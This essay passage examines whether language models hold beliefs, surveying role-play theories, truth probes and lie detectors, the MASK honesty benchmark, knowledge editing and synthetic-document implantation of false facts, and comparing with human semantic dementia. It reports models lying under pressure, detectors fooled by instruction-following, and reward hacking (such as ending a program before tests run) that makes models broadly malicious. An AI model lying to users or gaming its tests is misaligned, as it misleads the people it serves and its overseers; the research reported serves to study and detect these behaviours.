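Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a farmer who is convinced that pigs have wings, then asks what lives in the barn, and the chatbot describes a winged sow. The farmer believes that the sow has wings, in the way that characters in novels believe things, but the helpful assistant that the chatbot was playing earlier would deny it. Even if a probe classified the description as false, it would be unclear whose belief the probe had detected. Whether the chatbot has said something it believes to be false depends on which character, if either, counts as the believer.

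### Characters without an actor

Shanahan and colleagues think neither the model nor the character it plays has beliefs. In their view a chatbot is role-playing "all the way down", so the helpful assistant is just another character, and the model has no authentic voice behind it. They call the system that produces the characters a simulator. A character can appear to have beliefs, but the simulator has none, not even simulated ones.

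An actor playing the farmer would know all along that pigs have no wings. Shanahan and colleagues think this comparison misleads, because a model doesn't commit to one part in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, so it never had a particular object in mind. (A model that wrote the object down in hidden notes would avoid this, as they point out.)

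The same test gives a different result for the question "Do pigs have wings?" However often a user regenerates the answer, a good model will nearly always say "no", so something fixed the answer before the conversation began. Shanahan and colleagues allow for such cases. They imagine a chatbot that keeps saying France are the world champions because its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. They describe it as playing a truthful character using wrong information in the network, and deny that it literally believes the claim. But stored information that reliably determines what a truthful character says is already much of what an interpretationist means by a belief.

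Their account mainly covers models that have only been pretrained, and they say further training may blur the line between simulator and character. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further, writing in a debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the same network can continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth, and that it would be odd to say the network realizes Kennedy.

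*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies that the assistant fits the model's circumstances much better than Kennedy does. A model that takes itself to be an assistant will find the users, files and programming tools it expects. A model that takes itself to be Kennedy can't sign a check, and will have trouble explaining why it knows every common programming language. The post predicts that a model trained on many programming tasks would be hard to turn into one that believed it was a president in the 1960s. This is only a prediction, but a model with the farmer's beliefs would have a similar problem. If it designed pig pens according to those beliefs, it would put nets over them, and customers would complain.

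Some models accept a role but still present themselves as AI assistants. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Gemma 2 27B was told to act as a judge and introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate a judge.

### Three candidates for the believer

In his summary of *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers says that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to something that has "quasi-beliefs" and exists only within a conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes his definition, under which a system quasi-believes a claim if its behavior can be interpreted as that of something that believes the claim. Interpretationists would call this belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether it is. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of the apartment.

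*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's reasons for treating the conversation as the holder of beliefs. The trained network doesn't change as a conversation goes on, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs would fit it. The hardware doesn't fit either, because a server in New York may process a user's first message and one in Texas the next, while each chip serves many users at once. Chalmers therefore settles on a "thread", a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation's text from the one before. A thread can continue even if the company switches to another model between messages.

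The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that a shared transcript and similar networks connect these steps too loosely for the steps to make up one lasting believer. Keeling and Street (2026) call this position illusionism about characters. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes along the results of its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B predicts the word piece that follows the 101st, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favor treating a single model running in a single conversation as the believer, so switching models would bring in a new one. Their reply seems weaker than these figures make it look, because the same network could recompute all these numbers from the transcript.

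Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. Each candidate gives a different account of the farmer:

| Possible believer | The farmer says "yes" in one conversation and the assistant says "no" in another | The user ends the role-play and the chatbot now says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | It contradicts itself, or one answer was a pretense | It contradicts itself, or the farmer was a pretense |
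| One conversation | Two believers may disagree | One believer has changed its mind, or was pretending |
| A persona | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that the word "belief" is not much use if a single prompt can turn the assistant into a villain and reverse its quasi-beliefs. That would be a serious problem if the reversal were complete. But if the chatbot is pretending, something in the network should still represent pigs as wingless while the chatbot, playing the farmer, talks about their wings.

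### Darwin and the aether

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for this with truth probes. They had models play ten historical people, including Charles Darwin, and five typical figures from past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that people of the time believed, such as that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They wrote another 120 false claims, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in how the probes score them should come from the character and not from whether the claims are true.

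The researchers created each character by describing it in a prompt, giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. A longer procedure, Open Character Training, also trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, here harmful medical advice, makes it malicious in general.

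The probe had learned from simple true and false statements. The researchers rescaled its readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also tested behavior by putting a false claim in the model's mouth and replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift of the probe's reading toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
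|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row used different claims, and its probe figure is for the historical ones, such as denials of atrocities, which shifted the most.

The model with ordinary character fine-tuning identified itself as the character 98% of the time, yet the probe's readings hardly changed. The misaligned model gave clearly misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, but the probe's readings for it changed much more. How convincingly a model plays a part is therefore a poor guide to how much its representation of the facts changes.

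Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts and ordinary fine-tuning mostly change what the model says. They suggest that these methods call up a character already available in the network, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. Open Character Training falls in between, and it made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" to mean only the combination of probe readings and behavior, and they don't claim that models literally believe anything.

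A model may withdraw a claim just because someone objects, so the 14% needs a comparison. The same fine-tuned models stood by a claim 65% of the time when it was true and accepted in the character's era, but only 0.5% of the time when it was false and the character would have rejected it. They often withdrew an outdated claim while staying in character, as Darwin might by admitting he was unsure about the aether.

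The probe evidence is less direct, because the model was processing claims in the user's message rather than asserting them. The probe may also have responded partly to how often such statements appear in text. Still, its readings predicted behavior to some extent. The character-trained model stood by about 7% of claims with fairly low readings and 27% of those with fairly high ones.

If these results apply to the claim about pigs' wings, a chatbot that is only told to play the farmer still represents the claim as false, while one that developers trained at length to be the farmer might represent it as somewhat less false.

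### Lie detectors and the winged horse

Three months later, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on falsehoods that the models had produced themselves. They chose to count the assistant's belief as the model's. They define a model's default belief as the stance that the helpful assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, they asked each question five times at temperature 1, with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Five samples are enough to exclude most guesses but not rare errors. By their definition, a model lies whenever it contradicts its default belief, even if it is playing a character who would agree with the false claim.

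The researchers had three models play 15 characters who contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. One question for the wizard was "Is a winged horse a living animal?" They ended up with 1,486 questions, each with a truthful answer from the assistant and a false answer from the character for each model.

They first tested each answer after the prompt that had produced it, but a detector could succeed at this just by recognizing the flat-earther prompt. So they then placed both answers after the character's prompt. A separate test checked whether probes confused truth with obedience. It asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format.

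The table gives AUROC, the share of pairs ranked correctly, for Llama 3.3 70B (random guessing scores 0.5). The second row is the researchers' adaptation of the first, and the other eight rows before the last are earlier probes.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
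| The same statements as chatbot replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
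| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| The new probe's training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well in the first test, but several did far worse when the prompt no longer gave the answer away. When following the instructions meant giving a wrong answer, all but one scored that answer above the correct one. The exception is hard to trust, since it ranked most pairs backwards in the first test. These probes had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth in a well-behaved assistant, such as following instructions.

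The new probe was also a simple linear one and differed mainly in its training examples. These included plain facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, as well as questions with instructions to answer wrongly. For example, the model might be told always to answer "no" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The model assigned over 99% of the probability to the wrong answer, so the probe could not succeed by detecting which answer was obedient or likely.

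Its perfect score on the obedience test is expected, because the researchers designed the training to produce it. The 0.976 is more impressive because the training contained no characters of this kind. It suggests that information about the right answer remains in the network even after a prompt that would normally lead the model to deny it. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.892 for the wizard when both answers followed his prompt. This fits Ying and colleagues' earlier finding that a general truth direction also marks claims as true when they are true only in a story. A farmer with flying pigs would probably also be one of the harder cases.

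Other cues can still mislead a probe. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The results also don't show that the new probe detects default belief specifically. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so a probe that detected truth or common knowledge would have scored just as well. A further test could use questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong and a character gets right. On those questions, a probe for default belief should match the assistant's answers rather than the character's.

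Their definition of lying is also unusual because it includes false statements made in role-play, even though a user who asks the model to play a wizard isn't deceived when it does. The researchers chose this definition for safety, because a false answer can do the same harm whatever caused it. That is a good reason to want a detector that flags such answers, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant's beliefs are the model's own.

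### Asking first, then applying pressure

Researchers can test for lies without examining the network. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many honesty tests actually measure how much a model knows. They define inaccuracy as having a false belief, and lying as stating something one doesn't believe, with the aim of making someone else believe it. By these definitions, a patient who sincerely gives a false account after a brain injury is inaccurate but honest.

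Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. One prompt puts the model under pressure to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. In separate conversations, the model gets three neutral prompts about the same fact. For yes-or-no claims, it also gets two questions about related details. If the neutral answers agree with each other, they count as the model's belief, and clearly contradicting them under pressure counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has "no belief" about the claim and can't lie about it. Evasive replies don't count as lies either.

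Ren and colleagues left out silly or obviously fictional requests, such as asking a model to say that the Moon is made of cheese, so they would have excluded the farmer's pigs. But many of their scenarios give the model a role, and the benchmark doesn't separately check whether the model intends to deceive. It relies on scenarios in which a false statement would probably mislead someone.

| Model | Share of examples with a lie |
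|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 would lie. The distinction between honesty and accuracy is more likely to hold for newer models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This suggests that the lies were not just gaps in knowledge, because models that knew more should then have told fewer of them.

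### What a neutral answer can establish

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. A critic can object that this definition assumes models have beliefs. The test compares one set of outputs with another, so a program that looked up one reply for neutral questions and a different one for press statements would also count as a liar. Ren and colleagues accept that something without beliefs can't lie in their sense, so their results can't prove that models have beliefs.

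They also cite the fact that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, although a reference book would pass them too. Afterwards, they asked GPT-4o, in a prompt meant to take it out of its role, whether its earlier statement had been honest. Its replies matched the benchmark's scoring 83.6% of the time. This helps check the scoring, but GPT-4o could have answered by comparing its earlier statement with what the assistant would normally say, without remembering an intention to deceive.

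Even when a question is neutrally worded, a model's default answer on a sensitive subject may be the result of pressure, because training as an assistant rewards some answers and discourages others. This matters little for a question like whether pigs have wings, since no developer has a reason to make a model deny that they do. Some of the benchmark's examples also don't involve the model's beliefs. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the benchmark's six types of example gives the model facts privately in its instructions and encourages it to tell the user something else. A false answer there may well be deceptive, but it contradicts what the model has just read and doesn't show what it learned in training.

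The objection would also apply to people if we could only ask them what they believe. We usually do ask, when they have no reason to lie, but we trust their answers because the answers also predict what they do. Smolin and Wilder found something similar for capable models, whose stated probabilities predicted their bets and decisions. The benchmark doesn't test whether the neutral answer still guides a model while it is saying something else. An experiment could have an agent both sell and maintain a used car. If the agent told buyers the car had done 40,000 miles but ordered the parts it would need after 90,000, the higher figure would be guiding its actions, whatever character it was playing.

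## Changing a stored fact and seeing what follows

To test whether a model relies on a fact or merely contains it, researchers can change the fact. Suppose they edited a model to say that pigs have wings. If the model now believed this, the edit should also affect its answers to questions that never mention wings. The model should include wing bones when describing a pig's skeleton and put a net over a pigpen when designing one. It should still say that pigs have snouts and that cows have no wings. If the edit changed only the answer to "Do pigs have wings?", it would not have given the model a new belief.

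Some consequences are debatable. Ostriches have wings but can't fly, so a model could believe that pigs have wings and still choose an ordinary fence to keep them in. A fair test has to settle such details first.

### Editing one fact at a time

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* describes an early attempt to correct a model's mistakes one by one. Hase and colleagues trained a second network to calculate how the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, should change:

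θ* = θ + g(x, ŷ, y*, θ)

Here θ is the old weights, θ* is the new weights, x is a question, ŷ is the model's wrong answer, y* is the right answer, and g is the second network. The researchers also tried training the model on just the one corrected example, which worked surprisingly well.

Either way, the model almost always gave the right label to the corrected statement, such as "A viper is a vertebrate". It gave the right label to statements that followed from the correction, such as "A viper has a brain", 72% to 76% of the time, up from about 58% before the edit. With the researchers' own method, the gain was only 17 points.

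Edits also damaged unrelated answers, and the damage built up. After ten edits in a row, fewer than 8% of the unrelated answers about the same people stayed the same. Hase and colleagues changed each of 10,444 true-or-false answers in turn and recorded which others changed with it. They saw no sensible pattern in which answers changed together. The most disruptive 5% of edits each made at least 211 correct answers wrong. On another set of questions, though, about 96% of right answers stayed the same after an edit, compared with 75% of wrong ones, so the models seem to have held the right answers more firmly.

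Later researchers wrote more detailed tests of what an edit should change. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates one of them, RippleEdits, with the musician Prince. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should name that person when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded the label. The model should not change its answer about Prince's mother. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) points out that a new US president means a new first lady but doesn't change the country's capital or currency.

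Direct edits often fail to spread in this way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEdit, a leading method, on more complicated facts. It often implanted one part or consequence of a fact without the rest, and more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. AlphaEdit treats part of the network as a lookup table and links the entry for a subject to a new value. Linking "pig" to "wings" might not change whatever the model uses to design pigpens.

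### Pushing activations toward truth

Researchers can also change the activations while the model is writing, without changing the weights. In the earlier example of a network with two activations, "Pigs have wings" produced (1.4, 2), the truth direction was (2, −1), and the probe gave the sentence a 15% chance of being true. Adding half of the truth direction changes the activations to (2.4, 1.5) and raises the probe's estimate to 69%. This increase was guaranteed because the probe measures exactly this direction, so the experiment is informative only if the rest of the network responds too.

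*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes this kind of shift in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna models. The researchers used questions with labeled right and wrong answers to find the attention heads (parts of the network that carry information between words) most closely related to truth. They then pushed those heads' activations toward "true" as the model answered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Alpaca's truthfulness score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

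Alpaca evidently had information that it wasn't using well, and the shift affected what it wrote. But the researchers applied the same shift to every answer, so the gain can't show what the model believed about any one subject. The shift may have made Alpaca imitate a more careful speaker. Also, a direction that works for detecting truth may not work for steering a model, since Ying and colleagues found one that didn't.

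### From Dallas to Sacramento

In 2025, Anthropic researchers changed a single step in a model's reasoning. *Circuit Tracing* introduces their method, which starts by building a replacement model that imitates the original but swaps some hard-to-read parts for more interpretable components called features. The researchers trace how features affect one another, then check the result by altering features and watching the output.

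They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model first activated features for Texas, then combined them with features for naming a capital to get "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model said "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced that answer. (The model had a direct link of this kind as well, which worked alongside the two-step route.)

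This is good evidence that the model combines stored facts, as a believer would. But the researchers changed which U.S. state the model used in its reasoning, not its stored information about Dallas, and the change lasted only while they kept altering the features. Similarly, someone could replace "pig" with "eagle" inside the network and get the answer that the animal has wings, without giving the model a false belief about pigs.

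The same research, described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), found a separate mechanism for recognizing names. Claude's default is to say that it doesn't know, and features for familiar names switch this default off. Claude therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to say what sport an invented person called Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers turned on the features for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

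So a model can treat a subject as familiar without having the fact someone asks for, which would explain some invented answers. This is less helpful for explaining a mistake about pigs, because pigs are familiar, and recognizing them would let the model answer without checking whether the answer was right.

### Implanting a fact with documents

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant false facts the way models learn true ones, from a large amount of text. They began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim was true. The description settled questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would be a different length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. A description of a world with winged pigs would have to specify whether they fly.

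A language model then wrote about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and revised them to remove inconsistencies. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, one at a time, and compared the method with AlphaEdit and with a prompt written to be as convincing as possible.

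The researchers tested how deeply each false claim had been implanted in three ways. For the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they measured generality by asking the model to program a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To measure robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used a truth probe, trained on unrelated facts, to check whether the network represented the new claim as true and the old fact as false.

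Training on the documents and prompting both changed how the model handled related tasks. For example, a model trained to accept the cubic law of gravity changed its estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars. When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the claim, but most of the document-trained ones defended it and sometimes argued that their opponent should accept it. AlphaEdit did badly on all of these tests.

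The ordinary probe classified most implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or a prompt. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested these probes on topics left out of the probes' training. They used a smaller Llama model and implanted 20 false and 20 true claims by the same method, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting recent training.

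| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Could the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly held | No |
| Earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Mostly held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
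| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Sometimes collapsed | Yes |

Training on rewordings of a single description, rather than on varied documents, worked about as well for direct questions but much less well for tasks that depended on the claim indirectly. Asking a model only "Do pigs have wings?" is therefore not enough, because a model with a shallow implant could pass.

### Believing or playing along

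Slocum and colleagues tested whether the document-trained models were only role-playing by comparing them with an ordinary model told to pretend that a false claim was true. That model kept up the pretense well on direct questions, but dropped the claim much more readily than the document-trained models when told to examine its reasoning. It also often abandoned the claim in scenarios where acting on it would cause real harm. The document-trained models kept to the more plausible false claims even there, as someone who sincerely believed them would.

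The researchers put a notice on every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Surprisingly, this weakened only the blatantly false claims. But when they trained a model on chats that included an instruction to pretend a claim was true, the model didn't treat the claim as true once they removed the instruction. This fits the finding by Sturgeon and colleagues that playing a character mostly changes what a model says.

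The implanted claims' resistance to argument is harder to interpret, because a model that never seriously questions a claim will keep it even if the belief is weak. When Slocum and colleagues made a Qwen model reason for longer, it rarely changed its position partway through. In one case it mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training doesn't teach models to question their beliefs.

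The trained models abandoned the false claims much more often when shown web pages that contradicted them than when given arguments. Believers should respond to evidence, but fake pages supporting the falsehood swayed a model without that training about as easily. The models therefore responded to evidence but were not good at judging it.

### Why winged pigs would be hard to implant

The implants that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. The model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model had evidently retained the original law, and the task determined which law it used. Friedman and Duede's idea of fragmented belief describes this better than saying the model believed one law or the other.

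Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which implants would succeed. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most of their measures. Asking the model to rate the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well. The probability therefore behaves somewhat like a degree of belief, because it helps predict how hard it is to implant a contrary claim.

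They didn't try to implant a belief in winged pigs. Their closest claim was that honeybees defending a colony can fly at over 80 miles per hour, which they classed as blatantly false. Winged pigs would surely belong in the same group. A model trained on 40,000 documents about winged pigs might well describe the wings and design a covered pen, then retract all of it when asked to look for mistakes.

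Such brittleness may arise because many other facts support basic ones. The claim that pigs have wings would conflict with what a model has learned about mammals' limbs, farm buildings and cuts of meat. If the model drew on any of these while checking its answer, it could recover the original fact, as we would expect with a well-established belief.

Another explanation is that textbooks state the real law of gravity so often that 40,000 documents may not be enough to outweigh them. The claim that pigs have wings would be a better test, since texts rarely mention that they don't. If a model resisted that claim as strongly as cubic gravity, repetition of the fact itself would be unlikely to explain the resistance.

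The probes' success at detecting the blatant claims is weaker evidence. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, and that one of their probes relied partly on how normal a text seemed. A probe can therefore distinguish an implanted claim from a real fact even if the model believes both.

### False facts supplied in a prompt

Training a separate model for every false claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to build a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it on new false facts. In one test, the prompt included the claims that New York City was the capital of Canada and stood in the Himalayas, and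 the user asked for help with a travel guide to Canada's capital.

An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Blatantly false claims were again hard to implant, and the model abandoned claims more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single claim did.

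The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief inside the network. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". Many more of these words appeared in the lens readout when the original model processed answers based on a false claim. In a model trained on documents about one false claim, the count didn't rise for that claim but still rose for others. In the new model, it didn't rise for claims in the marked part of the prompt.

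Sutradhar and Roger found that training models on documents about a single claim also made them worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. Some implants may therefore have succeeded partly because the training made the model more likely to accept false claims in general. That can't be the whole explanation, because those models still treated other false claims as false.

### Whether an implant affects later learning

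Beliefs also affect what people learn from experience. Someone who thinks of lock-picking as a legitimate security service can practice it without coming to see themselves as a burglar. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) looked for a similar effect in reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, for instance by ending a program before any tests run. Models that learn to cheat can become malicious in other ways too, but a training prompt that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent that.

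Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea beforehand by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then approved of reward hacking, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it under challenge, so it passed behavioral tests like those of Slocum and colleagues. But when they trained it on coding problems where it could cheat, it became more malicious than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

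Documents could still influence later learning when they added a new connection. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat also adopted those views. Li, Wichers and colleagues likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that two models could adopt different values from the same later training if they had first been trained on different documents. The difficulty seems to be in overriding a connection the model already has, such as the one between cheating and being malicious.

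"Reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgment, and a plain factual claim might behave differently. Researchers could test this by implanting in a model the false claim that pigs have wings, then training it on texts about an invented breed of pig that never mention wings. If the model holds the implanted claim as a belief, it should assume that the new breed has wings too.

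## Human error from cognitive disorder

If an adult sincerely said that pigs have wings, we would still assume that this person, like other people, had many beliefs, and we would look for the cause of the error. It might be a brain disease, an injury or a psychiatric illness. Depending on the condition, the speaker might have lost the facts about pigs, picked the wrong word, filled a gap in memory or formed a conviction that no argument could change.

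Alexander compared GPT-3 with a healthy five-year-old. Patients with brain damage are a more useful comparison in one respect, because they can lose one ability and keep another when healthy people nearly always have both.

### A duck with four legs

Semantic dementia is a progressive disease that shrinks the front of the temporal lobes and destroys general knowledge about words and things. According to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, the loss affects every kind of concept, however doctors test for it, but reasoning, grammar and memory for events stay normal or nearly normal until late in the disease. In *The Dynamic Interplay between Loss of Semantic Memory and Semantic Learning Capacity*, patients learned made-up names for geometric figures. Even those who could no longer name a figure remembered which sheet it was on and exactly where.

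Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2003), in *A duck with four legs*, asked six patients and eight healthy people to draw 64 animals, fruits, tools and other things from their names. For each item, the researchers counted a feature as usual if at least six of the eight healthy people drew it. On average, the healthy group's drawings had 95% of the usual features, and the patients' had 53%.

The patients tended to leave out distinctive features. They also wrongly gave some animals features that most others have, so a duck might have four legs. They rarely added wrong features to manufactured objects, but made them simpler and more like boxes.

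Poor drawing skills can't explain this. The paper includes drawings of a duck and a lamp by a patient called JH, who could name only 10 of 64 pictures. She copied a complicated abstract figure perfectly and did better than at least 75% of people on a test of reasoning with patterns. Among the six patients, those who drew worst were also worst at naming pictures and at matching words to them, which suggests that a single loss of knowledge caused all three problems.

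In a second experiment, three other patients copied pictures well while looking at them. When they had to count to 15 before drawing, which took about ten seconds, their drawings began to include wrong features. They remembered abstract shapes over the same delay about as well as healthy people, though they scored at the bottom of the healthy range on the hardest ones. Apparently they drew the duck partly from what they still knew about animals, and most of the animals they knew about had four legs.

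The features that patients added were mostly ones that animals in general share. People with semantic dementia should therefore seldom say that pigs have wings, because a pig is already a typical four-legged animal. They would be more likely to forget a pig's snout or draw a duck without wings. BERT made almost the opposite kind of mistake, ranking "wings" first even for wolves.

People with semantic dementia lose knowledge gradually. Over 18 months, someone with the disease might call a picture of a duck "duck", then "swan", then "bird" and finally "animal". In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) gave 19 patients the names of things to draw, and also describe the loss as graded. There may be no particular day when a patient stops believing that ducks have two legs.

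Other kinds of brain damage can affect a person's knowledge of some subjects more than others. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) describes four people who had partly recovered from a viral brain infection. All four were much worse at identifying living things and foods than inanimate objects. Their mistakes about animals don't show that they had no beliefs about furniture, and a model's mistakes on one subject are similarly poor evidence about its beliefs on others.

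Someone with advanced semantic dementia who agreed that pigs have wings might not have a false belief about pigs. Some patients with the disorder refused to draw certain things because they had no idea what the names meant. The philosopher Stephen Stich described an elderly woman, Mrs. T, who had lost most of her memory but still answered "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what had happened to President McKinley. She couldn't say whether he was dead, or what an assassination was. Stich expected most people to say she no longer believed this, because she could connect it with almost nothing else.

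If a current chatbot writes that pigs have wings, it can usually also explain what a pig is, what wings are for and why no mammal of that weight could fly. Its mistake therefore doesn't come from a loss as widespread as Mrs. T's.

### The right fact and the wrong word

People with fluent aphasia, often after a stroke on the left side of the brain, speak easily but may say one word in place of another. They might say "wings" when they mean "legs", or "pigs" when they mean "pigeons", even though their beliefs about both animals are normal. A doctor could check their beliefs by asking them to draw a pig or choose between two pictures, since neither task requires finding the right word.

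Many of these patients also have trouble understanding what they hear, so it can be hard to tell a problem with words from a problem with facts. Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015), in *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, compared patients with these two conditions on a task that repeatedly presented the same few related items. Earlier descriptions suggested that sounds and images fail to activate the right concept properly in Wernicke's aphasia, and that patients with semantic aphasia have trouble choosing between competing concepts. The knowledge itself seems to survive in both conditions.

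A model that samples an unlikely word looks a little like the speaker who says "wings" and means "legs". But the speaker meant "legs" before saying the wrong word, and it is unclear whether a network contains anything like this intention. A truth probe that classified the model's sentence as false would be some evidence of such an intention. The models' mistakes about the car wash are more like errors from competition between concepts than like this slip.

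### Lost knowledge and blocked knowledge

In 1979, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed criteria for telling whether a patient has lost a piece of knowledge (a storage deficit) or still has it but can't reliably reach it (an access deficit).

Patients with a storage deficit should fail on the same items every time, and hints should not help them. They should keep general facts, such as that a duck is an animal, for longer than specific ones, and do better with common things than with rare ones. Patients with an access deficit should fail on different items from one test to the next. Hints should help them, and so should a longer pause between questions.

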